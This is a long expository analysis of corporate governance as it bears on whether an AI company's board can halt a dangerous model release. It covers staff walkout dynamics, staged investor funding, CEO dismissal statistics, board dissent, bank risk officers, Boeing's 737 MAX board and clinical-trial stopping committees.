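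Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, illustrate this with the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise* gives more detail. In 1994 American fund managers who held 30% of the shares opposed a generous option package for the chairman, Maurice Saatchi. Saatchi left, several key executives resigned soon afterwards, and they started a rival agency that took many important accounts. "I am not leaving the company," one of them wrote. "The company has left me." The fund managers had used their normal rights as owners, and the result seriously damaged the company.

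Rajan and Zingales think such walkouts have become easier because a group that leaves can raise money and buy its own equipment. This applies only partly to AI companies. An advertising executive can take clients with them, but AI researchers leave behind the trained models, the code and the contracts for computing power, which take money and time to replace. The researchers therefore depend on their employer much more than Saatchi's colleagues did, unless a rival with enough computing power is ready to hire them.

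Rajan and Zingales suggest that boards involve themselves early in how the company is organized. Saatchi's directors could have decided who reported to whom and which executives dealt with which clients, so that fewer relationships ran through one person. An AI company's board might similarly make sure that several people can run each critical system and that senior researchers know the directors. That is a lot to ask of a part-time board, and Rajan and Zingales concede that it may not be worthwhile, in which case the owners would have to share more of the profits with the staff.

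### How departures spread

When employees leave, the company becomes less valuable to those who remain, which can cause more to leave. In a simple illustrative model, staying is worth S(1 − x) to each employee, where x is the share of the staff who leave, and leaving is worth L. If half the staff leave, staying is worth half as much as it would be if nobody left. An employee is better off leaving once x exceeds 1 − L/S.

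Let S = 100. If the alternatives are poor and L = 20, an employee gains by leaving only if more than 80% of the others do. If L = 80, the tipping point is 20%, so the departure of a fifth of the staff is enough to start a collapse. In both cases the company can be stable with everyone in place, since staying is then worth 100 and leaving is worth less. Each employee's choice depends on how many others they expect to leave. A public letter in which hundreds of employees threaten to resign can therefore matter a great deal before anyone has left, because employees can learn from it what the others are likely to do.

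A rival's offer to hire everyone, such as Microsoft's to OpenAI's staff in November 2023, lowers the tipping point in two ways. First, it raises L directly. If the offer is worth the full 100, a single departure makes leaving the better choice for everyone else. Second, it removes the risk of losing out by leaving late. In an ordinary job market, the good vacancies fill up as people leave. Suppose leaving is worth 80 to the first person to go, but this falls steadily to 40 as everyone else leaves. The tipping point is then about 33%. A promise to take everyone on the same terms keeps L at 80 and lowers the tipping point to 20%.

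The emergency stop itself can reduce S, the value of staying. If a halted release lowers S from 100 to 90 while L, the value of leaving, is 80, the tipping point drops from 20% to 11%. If S falls below 80, everyone has a reason to leave even if nobody else does.

A company can design its pay to make a collapse less likely. Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025), in *Worker Runs*, recommend combining fixed wages with shares that vest over time or a bonus pool, so that those who stay receive more when others leave. In the illustration, if an employee who stays gets an extra 50x from what the leavers forfeit, and L is 80, the tipping point rises from 20% to 40%. They also find that paying identical workers differently can help, because those whose pay depends less on the company's results have less reason to run, so the company keeps a critical number of staff.

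Shares can also make employees more likely to leave when their colleagues do. As Vladimirov points out in *Financing Skilled Labor*, shares lose value if too many employees leave. At an AI company whose staff hold very valuable stock, the fall in the share price could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra shares. Vladimirov finds that companies in a strong bargaining position prefer to promise fixed pay at a later date, backed by a line of credit. A board planning for a revolt would want to back such a promise with cash that its opponents can't withhold.

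The illustration treats all employees as identical, but some care about the mission, some have visas that tie them to an employer, and some could quickly get a better job. Losing a few irreplaceable people may also do more harm than losing a random fifth of the staff. The threshold could therefore be much lower or higher than the formula gives.

### Investors who release money in stages

Investors often promise a large sum but pay it in installments, some of which depend on the company reaching a milestone. This gives them power over a board even when they can't vote to remove it. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion a month, has $4 billion in the bank, and expects its next $3 billion when it releases a new model. If the directors halt the release, the investors can withhold the $3 billion, and the company has four months to find the money elsewhere.

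Investors' decisions to withhold money can spread in the same way as employees' departures. If the company needs at least 80% of the next installment to survive, an investor who expects more than 20% to be withheld should hold back too, because cash paid into a failing company is probably lost. One large investor can therefore cut off funding that others would otherwise have provided.

However, investors with a lot at stake may be bluffing when they threaten to withhold money. Suppose an investor's existing shares would be worth $8 billion if the company survived a halt and nothing if it failed. If refusing to pay a $1 billion installment brought the company down, the investor would save $1 billion and lose $8 billion. The threat is believable if the investor can recover the value elsewhere, for example by hiring the staff, or if the directors are likely to give in before the money runs out.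 A board can wait to find out whether the threat is real if the company has two years of cash, but not if it has six weeks' worth. The board can also negotiate in advance for terms under which a safety halt extends the deadline for a milestone.

Staged payment can also favor stopping. Investors who worry that the chief executive is reckless can refuse the next installment even if the directors are too timid to act, so they may sometimes stop the company when the board has failed to.

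### Whether to attempt a stop that may not last

Directors who foresee all this will take it into account before they vote. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu begin their paper with Emerson's line, "If you shoot at a king, you must kill him." A failed attempt to stop the company can leave a board worse off than making no attempt, because the opponents may replace the directors with people who will not object next time.

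Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lasting halt gains 100 if the model is dangerous and loses 10 if it is harmless, while a halt that opponents reverse loses 30 in either case. Let d be the chance that the model is dangerous and p the chance that the halt lasts. A lasting halt is worth 100d − 10(1 − d), or 110d − 10, on average, so the board should attempt one if p(110d − 10) is greater than 30(1 − p). Directors who think there is a 30% chance of danger should go ahead if p is 80%, for an expected gain of 12.4. With the same evidence of danger but a p of 50%, they should not, because they would expect to lose 3.5.

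The table gives the chance of danger above which an attempt is worthwhile.

| Chance that the halt lasts | Chance of danger needed to justify an attempt |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even directors who are certain that the model is dangerous would keep quiet. An outsider might conclude that they had been careless or had not seen the evidence. In the first row, nobody can reverse the board's decision, so the board will halt models that are very probably harmless. That may be right if the harm from a dangerous model is as large as the directors believe, but if they overestimate it, nobody can correct them.

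Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Employees who think the board will lose have little reason to support it, and a candidate for interim chief executive will hesitate to take a job that may last only a few days. Their reluctance lowers p further. Directors can raise p before they vote by lining up a successor, securing cash and explaining their reasons to senior staff, but each step increases the risk of a leak.

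### How much weight the models can bear

The models are unreliable about the size of an effect, and sometimes even its direction. Adams and colleagues give the example of board size. Each of N directors bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only 1/N of the benefit, so each does less as the board grows. In one standard version, total effort is N(1/N)^(1/γ), where γ describes how steeply the burden rises with effort. Total effort increases with board size if γ is above 1 and decreases if it is below 1, and nobody knows γ for a real board. Adams and colleagues warn that when a model does give a definite answer, it may reflect only the model's particular assumptions.

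Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, list eight predictions of their 1998 model. They found strong support for five, including that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays, and knew of no tests of the other three. This makes the bargaining explanation credible for ordinary listed companies, where boards rarely dismiss anyone. But the directors in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model want a higher share price, and these models were not built to predict the behavior of a director who accepts a lower share price to prevent a public disaster.

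### Bainbridge, Bebchuk and how strong a board should be

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether it should be so hard for stockholders to overrule directors. Stephen Bainbridge defends the directors' authority in *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008). He argues that a large company has thousands of stockholders with different interests and little information, so someone must be able to decide for all of them. He draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that if one body reviews every decision of another, the reviewer holds the power to decide. On his view, a company cannot have anyone in charge without tolerating some mistakes and self-dealing by directors.

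Lucian Bebchuk makes the opposing case in *The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power* (2005). Under American law, stockholders generally cannot amend the certificate of incorporation unless the board proposes the change, and directors seldom propose changes that weaken their position. Bebchuk would let stockholders initiate such amendments, along with some major decisions such as a sale of the company. Directors who knew stockholders had this power would listen to them more, so stockholders would not need to use it often.

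Bainbridge's best reply is that investors seem content with the present rules. Founders who take a company public could give stockholders more power and charge more for the shares, yet they rarely do. The large funds that would use the new power might also have aims that other stockholders do not share. Bebchuk's best reply is that stockholders who know they are poorly informed can defer to the board, so having the power to intervene does not force them to use it badly. He also disputes the claim that protected directors can look after employees or the public, arguing that protection frees directors to serve their own interests.

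Bainbridge wants directors to have wide authority so that they can make stockholders wealthier, and neither he nor Bebchuk defends a board that gives up profit to protect strangers. The argument for a strong safety board has to be that much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, so even perfectly informed stockholders would order too few halts. Bebchuk's worry about unaccountable directors still applies, but this argument only justifies protecting decisions about dangerous models. Stockholders could keep their usual power over pay, mergers and the rest of the business. But stockholders who can replace the directors over a merger can also replace them over a halt and claim that the merger was the reason.

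## Statistical studies of boards that dismiss chief executives

Boards of large companies dismiss about 3% of their chief executives in a typical year. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, gets this figure from 3,627 listed North American companies between 1994 and 2019. Of the 5,005 departures, 1,260 were dismissals. A chief executive who faced a 3% risk every year for eight years, roughly the average time in the job, would have about a one-in-five chance of being dismissed.

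Such a low rate fits the models in which directors know too little to act or are afraid to vote against the chief executive. The rate would also be low if most chief executives did their jobs well enough to keep them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have studied which chief executives boards dismiss and whether independent directors behave differently from other directors.

### How researchers recognize a dismissal

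American companies must announce a chief executive's departure but not the reason for it. Both sides usually prefer to call a dismissal a retirement, so researchers have to infer which departures were forced. Most use a method that the economist Robert Parrino published in 1997. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the chief executive was fired, left under pressure, or left over a policy disagreement. If the chief executive is under 60, it also counts as forced when the company does not cite death, poor health or a new job, or when the chief executive retires with less than six months' notice. Researchers recheck these under-60 cases and remove any that have another convincing explanation.

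Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, applied this method to companies in the main S&P stock indices from 1993 to 2010. They found 619 forced departures and 1,941 voluntary ones, a forced turnover rate of 2.8% a year. However, many of the "voluntary" departures may have been forced, since their rate was 13.7% a year among the companies with the worst stock returns and 6.8% among those with the best. The method also finds almost no dismissals of chief executives over 60, because it treats their departures as retirements by default.

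Jenter and Lewellen therefore tried to measure how many chief executives leave because of poor results, whoever makes the decision. They assume that departures at the best-performing tenth of companies are unrelated to performance. If P₀ is the departure rate there and P is the rate at some lower level of performance, the chance of leaving because of poor results is (P − P₀)/(1 − P₀). P₀ is 7.7% and P is 18.7% in the worst-performing tenth, so the chance there is 12%. Across all companies, the chance averages 4.4% a year, and these departures make up 38% of the total. Their other method allows for some performance-related departures even at successful companies, and gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures.

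These estimates include chief executives who resigned before anyone asked them to, so they probably overstate how often boards act on poor results. The Parrino method probably understates it. Even by the highest estimates, most weak performers keep their jobs. Under the second method, a chief executive at the 5th percentile of stock returns has a 13% chance in a given year of leaving because of those returns.

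### Whether boards have become tougher

Huson, Parrino and Starks (2001), in *Internal Monitoring Mechanisms and CEO Turnover*, found that forced departures became more frequent between 1971 and 1994. The link between poor performance and dismissal did not change significantly, even though companies greatly reformed their internal governance over the same period. Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, found that 14.9% of chief executives at large American companies left each year between 1992 and 2005, a higher rate than studies of earlier periods had found. Their figure is much higher than Lyman's because it covers every kind of departure, including those after a takeover or bankruptcy.

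*CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), by the research firm exechange, gives more recent figures. It covers 2,705 departures since 2017 from companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American listed companies. The firm checks departure announcements for nine signs of pressure, such as short notice or faint praise from the board, and counts a departure as forced if it finds at least eight or if the company openly fired the person. On this measure, 18.7% of departures were forced in 2017, 41.6% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025.

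The increase looks smaller as a share of all chief executives. The firm counted 48 forced departures in 2017, about 1.6% of 3,000 companies, and 134 in 2024, about 4.5%. The average over the nine years is about 3.3% a year, close to Lyman's figure. A weak share price is also one of the nine signs, so the score cannot show whether boards mostly dismiss poor performers.

Headlines about record turnover usually refer to departures of every kind. Berta (2026), in *CEO Turnover Surges as Boards Bet on First-Time Leaders*, reports that 168 companies in the S&P 1500 named new chief executives in 2025, the most since 2010. That is about 11% of the index, close to the average of 11.7% a year that Jenter and Lewellen found for much the same group of companies between 1993 and 2011. The 2025 surge therefore seems to be a return to the older norm. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global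 CEO Turnover Index* (2026) lists 22 new chief executives in the S&P 500 in the first quarter of 2026, up from 20 a year earlier, but a German press release, *Trotz wachsender globaler Unsicherheit* (2026), reports fewer announced departures worldwide in the first half of the year than in any first half since 2018.

### How costly dismissal must seem to directors

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimates how costly dismissing a chief executive must seem to directors, given how rarely they do it. In the model, a board hires a chief executive without knowing their ability. Each year's profits depend on both ability and luck, so the board learns gradually, and it fires the chief executive once its estimate of their ability falls below a certain level. If firing cost nothing, the board would replace anyone who looked worse than the likely successor. Taylor estimates the cost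 by finding the value at which boards in the model fire chief executives as rarely as real boards do.

The average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost stockholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to entrenchment, meaning harm to directors that stockholders do not share, such as a broken friendship or a risk to the directors' own seats. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports much larger averages from the published paper, about $1 billion per firing for entrenchment and $300 million for direct costs such as severance. According to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011), the model predicts that boards would dismiss about 13% of chief executives a year, instead of 2%, if directors ignored the harm to themselves. Taylor estimates that removing entrenchment would raise company value by 3%, if nothing else changed.

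The true cost may be lower than Taylor estimates. If the usual method misses half of all dismissals, boards are less reluctant to dismiss than Taylor's data suggest. Taylor's model also assumes that a chief executive's ability never changes. If that were true, boards should give old results as much weight as new ones, but Jenter and Lewellen find that results from three years ago count for only a third as much as last year's, and that boards mostly ignore anything older. A board that expects the fit between a chief executive and the company to change has a reason to wait other than friendship. Taylor adds that stockholders may knowingly accept a friendly board because it helps them recruit a talented chief executive.

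Lyman extends Taylor's model and finds that boards learn about a chief executive's quality very slowly. After 15 years, about 40% of their initial uncertainty remains. Those boards receive profit figures every quarter, but the directors of an AI company have no such regular measure of how well a chief executive is handling a danger that has not yet caused harm, so they would probably learn even more slowly.

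### Whether independent directors behave differently

*Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) compared boards on which outsiders held at least 60% of the seats with boards dominated by the company's own managers. Chief executives were more likely to resign after poor results when outsiders dominated the board. The study did not separate forced resignations from voluntary ones, so its evidence of board pressure is the stronger link between poor results and resignations at companies with outsider-dominated boards. *Internal Control Mechanisms and Forced CEO Turnover*, a later dissertation on 94 forced departures, found that poorly performing chief executives lost their jobs sooner at companies with more independent directors, and at companies where directors other than the chief executive owned more shares. The finding on share ownership is awkward for companies that want their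 overseers to have no financial stake.

These comparisons cannot show that independence causes dismissals, because companies choose their boards. A company that intends to hold its managers to account may appoint more outsiders and also fire more people. In *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2015), Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis addressed this problem by studying the 2003 stock-exchange rules that required independent majorities and independent nominating committees. Companies that had to change their boards became more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results, relative to companies that already complied. This result, which used the Parrino method, is the best evidence that independence itself makes a difference. Guo and Masulis also found that an independent nominating committee had an effect even if the board already had an independent majority, which suggests that it matters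 who chooses the directors.

Directors can meet the stock exchanges' tests of independence and still be close to the chief executive. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for backgrounds that directors and chief executives shared, such as the same university, home region or military service, at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), they report that 87% of the boards were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were when directors with such social ties did not count as independent. The boards that met both definitions paid chief executives less and were quicker to replace them after poor results. The evidence on replacement is weaker than the evidence on pay, because the study covered only about 100 companies and included few dismissals.

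In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen classed directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. At large American companies from 1996 to 2010, forced departures of chief executives were less closely tied to poor results when a larger share of directors was co-opted. The share of directors who were both independent and not co-opted predicted a board's behavior better than the ordinary measure of independence. These findings fit Hermalin and Weisbach's theory that successful chief executives bargain for friendlier boards.

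The co-option measure would be misleading at a company where a trust or foundation picks the directors. A safety expert whom trustees appointed over the chief executive's objections would count as co-opted, while a founder's old friend who had been on the board from the start would not.

Lyman estimates that independence has a small effect. Boards with few independent directors act as if replacing the chief executive costs about 15% more than it does for boards with many. The effect may be small because the usual measure counts co-opted directors and old friends as independent, or because outsiders come to feel much the same loyalty and fear as insiders.

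The connection between independence and a company's success is weaker still. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black studied more than 900 large American companies and found that those with more independent boards did not do better. They also found that companies tended to add independent directors after becoming unprofitable. This could hide a benefit in a simple comparison, but they saw no sign that the additions helped.

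Investors seem to value independent directors. In *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied directors' sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007, because nobody could have timed these to suit the company. Share prices fell by an average of 0.85% when an independent director died, or $85 million for a company worth $10 billion. Part of the loss reflects the director's skills and contacts, although Nguyen and Nielsen tried to separate these from the value of independence.

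The two findings are compatible. If boards dismiss only 3% of chief executives a year, even much better choices about whom to dismiss would barely affect average profits. Both studies measure the benefit to stockholders, so they provide little evidence about whether independence is worth having for safety. A board that prevented a public disaster at great expense to its company would count as a failure in both studies.

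### Founders and large shareholders

Founders still run many AI companies, and they leave in different circumstances from other chief executives. Jenter and Lewellen count a chief executive as a founder if the person already held the job when the company first appeared in stock-market databases. This rough definition includes some hired managers. The table gives their estimates of the yearly chance of departure. The first row uses the Parrino method, and the other two use Jenter and Lewellen's own method.

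| Type of departure | Founders | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Caused by poor performance | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| For any other reason | 3.4% | 6.3% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance. Founders who do badly seem to lose their jobs about as often as anyone else, though often without an open dismissal. The last row shows a clear difference, as founders are about half as likely to leave for reasons unrelated to performance. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that founders may rarely retire while things are going well, or that boards may find it hard to remove them for anything except a poor share price. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, a board would find it hard to remove a successful founder over safety.

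In *Ownership Structure and Top Executive Turnover* (1997), David Denis, Diane Denis and Atulya Sarin found that top executives were less likely to leave when officers and directors owned more of the company, after allowing for stock returns. They were more likely to leave when an outside investor held a large block of shares. Executives who own shares could be protected by their votes, but ownership could also encourage them to do better work, so this is only indirect evidence about power.

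Dismissal statistics are least informative about chief executives who control a majority of the votes. Directors have little reason to try to dismiss someone who can replace them, so a low dismissal rate would not show whether they were satisfied or had given up.

### Dismissing a successful chief executive

Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, found that companies' accounting results worsened relative to their rivals' before a chief executive left and improved afterwards. Share prices rose on average when companies announced the change. By contrast, directors who dismissed a chief executive in order to stop an AI company would be removing someone whose results were excellent, and they would expect the share price to fall.

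Investors also often push for a change of chief executive. The search firm Russell Reynolds, in *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, counts 141 campaigns in 2025 by activists, investors who campaign for changes at a company, and credits activists with a meaningful share of the chief executive departures at S&P 500 companies. Jenter and Lewellen studied 209 cases in which an activist bought more than 5% of a company's shares. In the year of the purchase, 18% of the chief executives left, compared with 12% in other years. But they found no significant effect of activism on departures at companies that were performing very well.

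Some boards dismiss chief executives for reasons other than poor results. Jenter and Lewellen judge that 82% of forced departures were probably due to performance. The other 18% would be roughly 110 people in their sample, or about one chief executive in 185 each year. This group includes people dismissed over personal scandals or policy disputes, and people the method misclassified. None of the studies reports how many of these boards were trying to prevent harm to the public, or how many acted against investors' wishes.

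Misconduct is the closest parallel with a reasonable number of cases. Jenter and Lewellen followed 412 chief executives who were in office when a period of financial misconduct ended, such as false accounts, misleading investors or backdating stock options. Over the next five years 21% of them left each year, compared with 12% in other years, and about half of these departures were forced. After allowing for stock returns, misconduct raised the yearly chance of a performance-related departure from 6% to 16%. But it did not significantly increase departures among chief executives whose companies had very high returns. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards "appear willing to forgive misconduct if firm performance is sufficiently high."

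This result is the most relevant statistical finding for an AI company, and it is discouraging for anyone who relies on the board to act against a successful chief executive. It is uncertain, however, because the chief executives who left after misconduct had trailed their industries by an average of 28% over three years. The sample may therefore contain few who were very successful, and a real effect among them could be too small to detect. Accounting fraud harms stockholders directly, so a board that forgives it for the sake of good returns might be even more tolerant of a risk that falls on outsiders, though directors might take a danger to life more seriously than backdated stock options.

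Departures over personal conduct are rarer. The Russell 3000 count includes 44 departures amid misconduct allegations over nine years, or about one for every 600 companies each year. The number may be rising. *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (Ewen, 2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 17 departures over alleged professional misconduct in the first nine months of 2026, up from 5 in all of 2025 and 8 in 2024. With numbers this small, a change in press attention or in what the firm counts could explain much of the increase.

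Chief executives of better-performing companies have also been leaving more often. *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025), by the Conference Board, a business research group, reports that 12% of S&P 500 companies outside the worst-performing 25% changed chief executive in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. Among the worst-performing 25%, the figure was 14%. The Conference Board says that many of these changes reflected a new strategy or long-term succession planning, so they are not evidence that boards have become willing to fire successful chief executives.

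Individual cases show that such a dismissal is possible and that directors can suffer for it. In 2010 the board of the computer maker HP forced out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, for ethics violations, although the company had done well under him. The decision stood, but Fortune reports that the next chief executive, with the help of a new chairman, asked for directors to volunteer to resign so that the two could rebuild the board with people they knew. In Taylor's model, the low rate of dismissals implies that directors expect this kind of personal harm if they fire a chief executive.

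The chipmaker Nvidia had a different outcome in November 2026. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly resigned on November 12. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the chairman then said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, but the directors voted unanimously to do so days later. Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that President Trump had called for the reinstatement and took credit for it, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Varghese reports in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the shares jumped more than 30%.

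A governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) saw a "lack of courage" in the directors' decision. The directors may also have had a good reason to change their minds, since Trump said the administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns. Huang had resigned, so the board was not reversing a formal dismissal, but it failed to keep a successful founder out for even two weeks under pressure from a government that had no vote in the company. The statistical studies do not measure that kind of pressure.

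Those studies also miss most reversals. Jenter and Lewellen record a departure when the chief executive named in an annual database changes, so they would not count someone whom the board dismissed on a Friday and took back the following week. The 3% base rate is therefore the rate of dismissals that lasted. To estimate the chance that a dismissal will last, researchers would need a list of attempts that included failed votes and decisions that boards later reversed. The samples also consist of listed companies, so they would have excluded OpenAI in 2023 even if they had counted reversals.

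## How often boards halt projects

Nobody keeps a count of the projects that company boards have halted. A listed company must announce its chief executive's departure, but a project usually leaves no public trace if the directors refused it or if managers dropped it because they expected a refusal. Two groups of researchers have come close to a count by studying what directors said in meetings and how they voted. Both found that directors very rarely opposed management.

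### Minutes and votes

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies that the government wholly or partly owned. The minutes covered 402 meetings of boards and their committees between 2007 and 2009 and recorded what each person said. Directors rejected the chief executive's proposal, completely or in part, in 2.5% of decisions. The rate was 4.5% on personnel and benefits but only 1% on business issues, the category closest to halting a project.

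Management offered directors a single option 99% of the time. One chief executive who had to replace a major strategic partner chose the new one before telling the board. The directors voted two meetings later, and only on the legal papers.

The directors rarely refused proposals, but in 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took initiatives of their own or voted against the chief executive at least once. They also argued before votes and then usually gave way. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that wanted deep cuts in the annual budget. One made the chief executive write a new budget. The other approved the original after the chief executive said that the directors' interference came close to a vote of no confidence. The chief executive of an AI company could say the same to directors who wanted to delay a model.

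In another case, a chief executive stopped reporting operating figures after they kept getting worse. The directors took many months to agree that the chief executive should go, and the public announcement mentioned only a new job elsewhere. At least two of the four departures in the sample were forced but looked voluntary from outside, which supports the suspicion that the usual statistics miss many dismissals.

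These boards were unusual in that government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. The minutes also leave out private phone calls. But evidence from a much larger group of Chinese companies is similar. Since 2004 China has required listed companies to publish the votes of independent directors who object to a proposal. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) counts 859 proposals up to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. It estimates that this happened at about 0.6% of board meetings. Usually only one director objected, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed.

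Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal and found that younger directors were more likely to object, as were those with more press coverage or more seats on other boards. Lawyers objected most, and people who ran other companies objected least. Directors with a social tie to the company's chairman or chief executive, such as coming from the same province, were also less likely to object.

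Independent directors in China can serve only two terms. Those in their first term, who needed support for a second, objected less than those in their last. Dissenters were reappointed less often than other directors (44.6% compared with 55.6%). This is evidence of the penalty for dissent that Warther's model of boards assumes.

Researchers disagree about how dissent affects directors' careers. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenting directors gained seats at other companies, while *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that Chinese directors who objected tended to lose seats. Fear of punishment can also encourage directors to dissent. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after a regulator had penalized someone in their network for negligence.

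An objection could matter even when the proposal passed. Share prices fell 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, banks lent the company less, and the securities regulator almost always investigated. Dissent had these effects because the law made it public. American companies do not have to publish how their directors vote, so a director who loses a 6–1 vote on releasing a model would probably have to resign or speak out to alert anyone outside the company.

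### Banks with powerful risk officers

Directors might refuse more often, or need to refuse less, if a senior person in the company had the job of looking for danger. Many banks have a chief risk officer for this purpose. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into one score:

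- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

The main outcome was "tail risk," the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, the same bank also tended to have lower tail risk in the year after a higher score.

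A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of lasting differences in culture between banks. The banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls over the following decade, even though they had the most obvious reason to improve them. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

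The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided a better test by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one of the two comparisons gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

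Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a risk officer helps, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how important that person was. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's study had a risk officer by 2008, on a loose definition, but fewer than half of those officers were among the five best-paid executives a year later. An AI company that appoints a head of safety because critics expect one should not assume that anything will change. The case for giving that person high rank is stronger, though still unproven. Neither study counted how often a risk officer or committee stopped something.

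### Boeing's board after the first 737 MAX crash

On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. Boeing's stockholders later sued the directors for neglecting their legal duty of oversight, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let the main claim proceed. The ruling gives an unusually detailed account of a board that did not order a halt. Its facts come from the stockholders' complaint and its attached documents, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

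Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. An internal group reviewed safety problems but did not report to the directors, and no employee complaint about the safety of the 737 MAX ever reached them. When the directors approved the aircraft in 2011, they left all further design decisions to the chief executive, who did not have to consult them again.

Soon after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the existing fleet would suffer a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing's own analysis supported this estimate. But when chief executive Dennis Muilenburg first wrote to the directors, a week after the crash, he told them in a half-page email that the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the system, a director forwarded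 a summary of the news to Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was "categorically false."

The board first met on November 23, in an optional telephone call. In its notes for the call, management explained MCAS and a planned software update, but also defended the aircraft and complained about outside critics. At the regular two-day meeting in December, the directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs.

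A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Two days later, as other countries grounded the aircraft, Muilenburg told the directors that those governments were responding to political pressure, not new facts. The FAA, the last major regulator to act, grounded it on March 13 over Boeing's objection. The board did not hold a call on whether Boeing should ground the aircraft itself until after the FAA had acted. Zurn notes that no minutes or agendas from the previous four months mention the idea.

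Poor information explains much of this, but not all of it. The directors had access to press reports, and at least one read them. They had only Muilenburg's team to tell them whether the reports were right, and they did not look for another source. They could have asked questions without defying investors or staff. In March, one director pointed out that another company's board, on which he had served, began every meeting with product safety. In April, with the aircraft already grounded, the directors spent over two hours on the 737 MAX, examined MCAS critically for the first time and set up a committee to study safety.

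### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Many large trials of new medical treatments have a data monitoring committee, whose main job is to decide whether the trial should stop. The committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who do not work for the company paying for the trial and have no financial interest in the result. During the trial, a separate statistician shows them how patients in each group are doing. The company and the doctors treating the patients normally do not see these comparisons.

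The committee and the company agree in advance on a stopping boundary, which is how strong the evidence must be before the committee considers stopping. Without one, repeated checking would produce too many false alarms. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding one anyway, but five checks during a trial raise that chance to about 14%.

The Haybittle-Peto rule is a simple stopping boundary. In its common form, the committee considers stopping early only if there would be less than a 0.1% chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good. The final analysis still uses the usual 5% threshold.

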